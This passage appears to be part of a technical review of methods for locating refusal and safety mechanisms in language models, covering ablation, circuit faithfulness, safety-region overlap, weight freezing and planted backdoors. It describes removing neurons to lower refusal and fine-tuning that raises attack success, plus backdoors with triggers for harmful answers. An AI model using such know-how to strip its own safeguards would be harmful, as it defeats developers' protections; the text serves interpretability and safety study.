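| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 17.0 | 8.0 | 0.47 | 1.88 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.5 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.5 | 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.97 |

Across all ten models, stock phrases fell by an average of 24.6 points on the first collection, and judged refusals fell by 10.1. Phrase matching would therefore have made the neurons look more than twice as important. It would also have made them look much more important in Qwen3.5-9B than in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, although judged refusals fell by about the same amount in both.

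On the 472 requests, the ratio of the fall in judged refusals to the fall in stock phrases ranges from 0.09 to 1.88. It can exceed 1 if the model keeps a stock phrase but then complies, or if the refusals it stops giving never contained one. Li and colleagues describe the effect as a change of decision in the eight of the ten models with ratios of 0.37 or more. That is generous at the lower end, where judged refusals fall by little more than a third as much as stock phrases.

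The ratio also depends on the prompts. For the same 123 neurons in Gemma-4-31B, it is 0.09 on one collection and 0.97 on the other. The lower figure is imprecise, because a fall of 2 points is only four prompts out of 200. The judge could also miss a breakdown that a test of general ability would reveal, because its instructions count a generic non-answer as a refusal.

### New prompts and harmless requests

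A reported set needs to be tested on prompts from other collections, as well as on held-out prompts from the same one. The image neuron in Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had no effect on a different collection was not an isolated case. In the eight models where Li and colleagues found image neurons, patching those neurons lowered refusal of held-out images from the same pool by a median of 17 points. That result alone would have supported the claim that a handful of neurons control refusal of harmful images. But on images from other sources, the effect ranged from a 6.3-point fall in refusal to a 3.7-point rise. The difference is probably due to one collection having supplied 82.5% of the harmful images used in the search.

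The results for the text neurons were more robust, but not consistently so. In Gemma-4-31B, refusal fell by 17.5 points on held-out requests but by only 2 on a different benchmark. The results of Zong and colleagues' layer transplants also depended on the benchmark.

Testing a set on harmless requests helps to show what it does. If ablating the set lowers refusal of harmful and harmless requests equally, its members probably support refusal in general and do not detect harm. Li and colleagues' models refused enough harmless requests to make this test possible. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 6.1% of them without an image, 37.1% with an unrelated safe photograph and 41.6% with a harmful one. But they report over-refusal only for the intact models, so it remains unclear whether the text neurons detect harm or support refusal in general.

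### Repeating the search with other settings

Even a fixed set of components can get very different scores depending on how it is tested. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) studied faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that a circuit keeps when the experimenter ablates everything else. They list six choices in such a test, including the size of the units, the replacement values and whether to ablate components or the connections between them. Seven well-known studies had used seven different combinations.

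For the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, the original study reported a faithfulness of 87%. Other reasonable ways of measuring faithfulness gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit scored the right name further above the wrong one than the full model did, or below 0%, meaning it scored the wrong name higher. Ablating connections gave higher scores than ablating components, and replacing ablated values with values from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Miller and colleagues point out that the original researchers would have had much less confidence in their circuit if they had seen some of these scores, and might have chosen different connections.

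The result also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, and the circuit does so by 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's total by the full model's gives $4/5$, or 80%. Averaging the percentages for the two prompts, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. An average can also hide large errors in both directions. On single prompts, some percentages for the name-completion circuit reached the tens of thousands.

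The same problem appears in a later paper, *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), where one circuit in a small model had a faithfulness of 348%. Lowering the threshold for including components brought the scores towards 100%, but not steadily, so the score at one threshold is a poor predictor of the score at the next.

Repeating a search on different data can also change the set itself. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, applied published methods to ten collections of harmful prompts each. They measured how far the ten resulting sets overlapped by dividing the number of components in all ten by the number in at least one:

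$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|S_1 \cap \cdots \cap S_{10}|}{|S_1 \cup \cdots \cup S_{10}|}$$

SNIP is the gradient score that Wei and colleagues used. Wanda multiplies a weight's size by the activity of its input. The last column excludes components that also rank highly for ordinary answers.

| Method | Unit | Overlap | Overlap, safety only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
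| Wanda | weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | row or column of a weight matrix | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | weight in small matrices added by fine-tuning | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Li, Su and colleagues conclude that these methods do not reliably find a stable safety region. For a fourth approach, SafeLayer, they could not reproduce the step that uses over-refusal to identify the exact layers.

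The figures look worse than they are, because overlap among ten sets is a strict measure. If ten sets of equal size have an overlap of 0.29, between 31% and 80% of each set is common to all ten. The share is 31% if each remaining component appears in nine of the sets, and 80% if each appears in only one. Ten random sets of 1% of the weights would have almost no weights in common. So the methods do find a common core, but a good part of it is also used for ordinary answers.

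The source of the data matters more than the number of samples. In a test of SafeNeuron on Llama 3 8B, nine of the ten data collections came from one source. Adding the last of those nine reduced the safety-only overlap by 3.3%, so the result looked stable. When the one collection from a different source was added last, the overlap fell by 23.7%.

Low overlap does not prove the sets are wrong, since they may be interchangeable. Testing each set on the prompts used for the others would help show whether they are, but Li, Su and colleagues leave the relation between overlap and effect on behaviour to future work.

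### Editing the place where a search finds a behaviour

Researchers often support a claim about where a model stores something by changing the model there and getting the intended result. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. To locate each fact, they added noise to its subject, such as "Paris", then restored the MLP activity of five neighbouring layers at a time and measured how far this brought back the right answer. They then replaced the fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that changes the MLP weights of a single layer.

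How much a layer restored barely predicted how well edits to it worked. In layer 6, the method's usual choice, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the restoration results raised this to only 94.8%.

Edits averaged over 96% success in every tested layer except the last, which may have left little to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer accounted for an average of 58.5% of the variation. Much of the variation was therefore still unexplained, but the restoration results accounted for at most 3.2 percentage points more.

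They suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that a change in one layer can override what others contribute. If so, finding where a model carries information is a different problem from finding where a change will work. A correct refusal set could still be a poor place for a repair, and a successful repair does not show that refusal was located there before the repair. The latter point agrees with Wang and Veitch's results for random heads.

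### Freezing weights during fine-tuning

If a set of weights accounts for refusal, freezing those weights might protect refusal when developers train the model further. Wei and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B by freezing the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuning the rest on harmless instructions. The table gives the attack success rate after fine-tuning.

| Weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 | 100 |
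|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing clearly helped only when there were ten examples and about half the weights or more were frozen. Even this benefit may have little to do with safety weights, since freezing any two thirds of a model limits how far it can change. A comparison with freezing randomly chosen weights would distinguish the two explanations.

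Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original mechanism. A simpler explanation is that a component's activity can change even when its weights are frozen, because its input comes from earlier layers that are still changing. A set could therefore be fully responsible for refusal in the original model and still fail to preserve it when frozen during fine-tuning.

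The SafeSeek fine-tuning result in the first section appears to contradict this. The "96.5% safety retention" in the abstract is the average of two models' rates of harmless answers after training, 93.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 99.2% for Qwen3 8B. The rates before training were 94.5% and 100%, so both models kept about 99% of their original safety. After fine-tuning with LoRA, a standard method that trains small added matrices, the rates were 89.8% and 97.6%.

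It is unclear which weights Yu and colleagues froze. The abstract says that they left the circuit out of training, but the method section describes the reverse, updating only the circuit and freezing everything else. The two designs have different implications:

- If they froze the circuit, the experiment resembles that of Wei and colleagues but was much gentler. Ordinary fine-tuning cost their Llama model less than 5 points of safety, while in the earlier study it raised the attack success rate to 94%. Freezing might protect refusal against a small disturbance and fail against a large one.
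- If they trained only the circuit, over 98% of the Llama model's units stayed fixed. Safety may have survived because so little of the model could change. Training a random set of the same size would test this, but they compared their method only with standard fine-tuning.

The results therefore don't clearly conflict. The models and training data also differed. Li, Su and colleagues cite two further studies, SafeLayer and SafeNeuron, which reported that freezing preserved safety, so the disagreement involves more than two studies.

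### Models with a known answer

The most direct check is to run a search on a model whose mechanism is already known. Tracr builds such models by compiling a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. The two small networks on which ACDC did poorly with values from corrupted prompts were built with Tracr.

Miller and colleagues traced the failure to the answer key. One of the models outputs, at each position in a text, the share of characters so far that are "x". A connection from the input to an attention head carries the characters' positions, which are the same in every text. Replacing the connection's value with its value from another text therefore changes nothing, so the search removes the connection. Setting the value to zero erases the position information, so the search keeps the connection. When Miller and colleagues used an answer key that matched the type of ablation,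 all three search methods they tested recovered both circuits perfectly.

Planted backdoors allow a similar test in full-sized models. Yu and colleagues trained three backdoors into Llama 3.1 8B that made it refuse, give harmful answers or misclassify news when a trigger appeared. Removing 0.13% to 0.42% of neurons cut the triggers' success rates from 91–100% to 0–15%. On texts from another source, the news backdoor still worked 30% of the time. Its trigger was a poetic style, which may be harder to isolate than a fixed string.

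Backdoors also make it easier to recognise a broken model, because the right behaviour without the trigger is known. For the refusal backdoor, the similarity of the model's answers to reference answers rose from 2.9% to 52.7% after the removal, close to the original model's 50.1%. In the run that destroyed the model's mathematical ability, the similarity was 0%.

However, planting a behaviour by fine-tuning does not reveal which neurons carry it. Yu and colleagues also found a set of neurons, 1.7% of Llama's total, that reproduced the refusal backdoor by itself. They describe this set as separate from the model's normal abilities because its overlap with the cleaned model was only 1.70% of all neurons, but that is practically the whole set. So at most about an eighth of the neurons they removed to stop the backdoor can belong to the set that reproduces it. The two searches found almost entirely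 different neurons for the same planted behaviour, and the experiment does not show which of them the fine-tuning had used.

For ordinary trained models, benchmarks compare search methods by how well their circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, introduced one with four tasks and five models, though none of the tasks involves refusal. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes one of its scores, which measures the distance between circuit and model over all circuit sizes:

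$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the model's connections, and $f$ is its faithfulness. A perfect score is 0. The score averages over circuit sizes, so it does not depend on a single threshold, and it penalizes a circuit with 348% faithfulness for exceeding 100%. But it still depends on the ablation and does not test whether any circuit is minimal.

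In the benchmark's circuit-finding part, learned masks and attribution methods such as attribution patching did best. This supports using them to decide which components to test first, at least when the components are whole heads and MLP layers, as they were in this test. Another part tests methods for finding meaningful variables inside a layer's activity. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to split that activity into many rarely active features, and in this part those features did no better than ordinary neurons.
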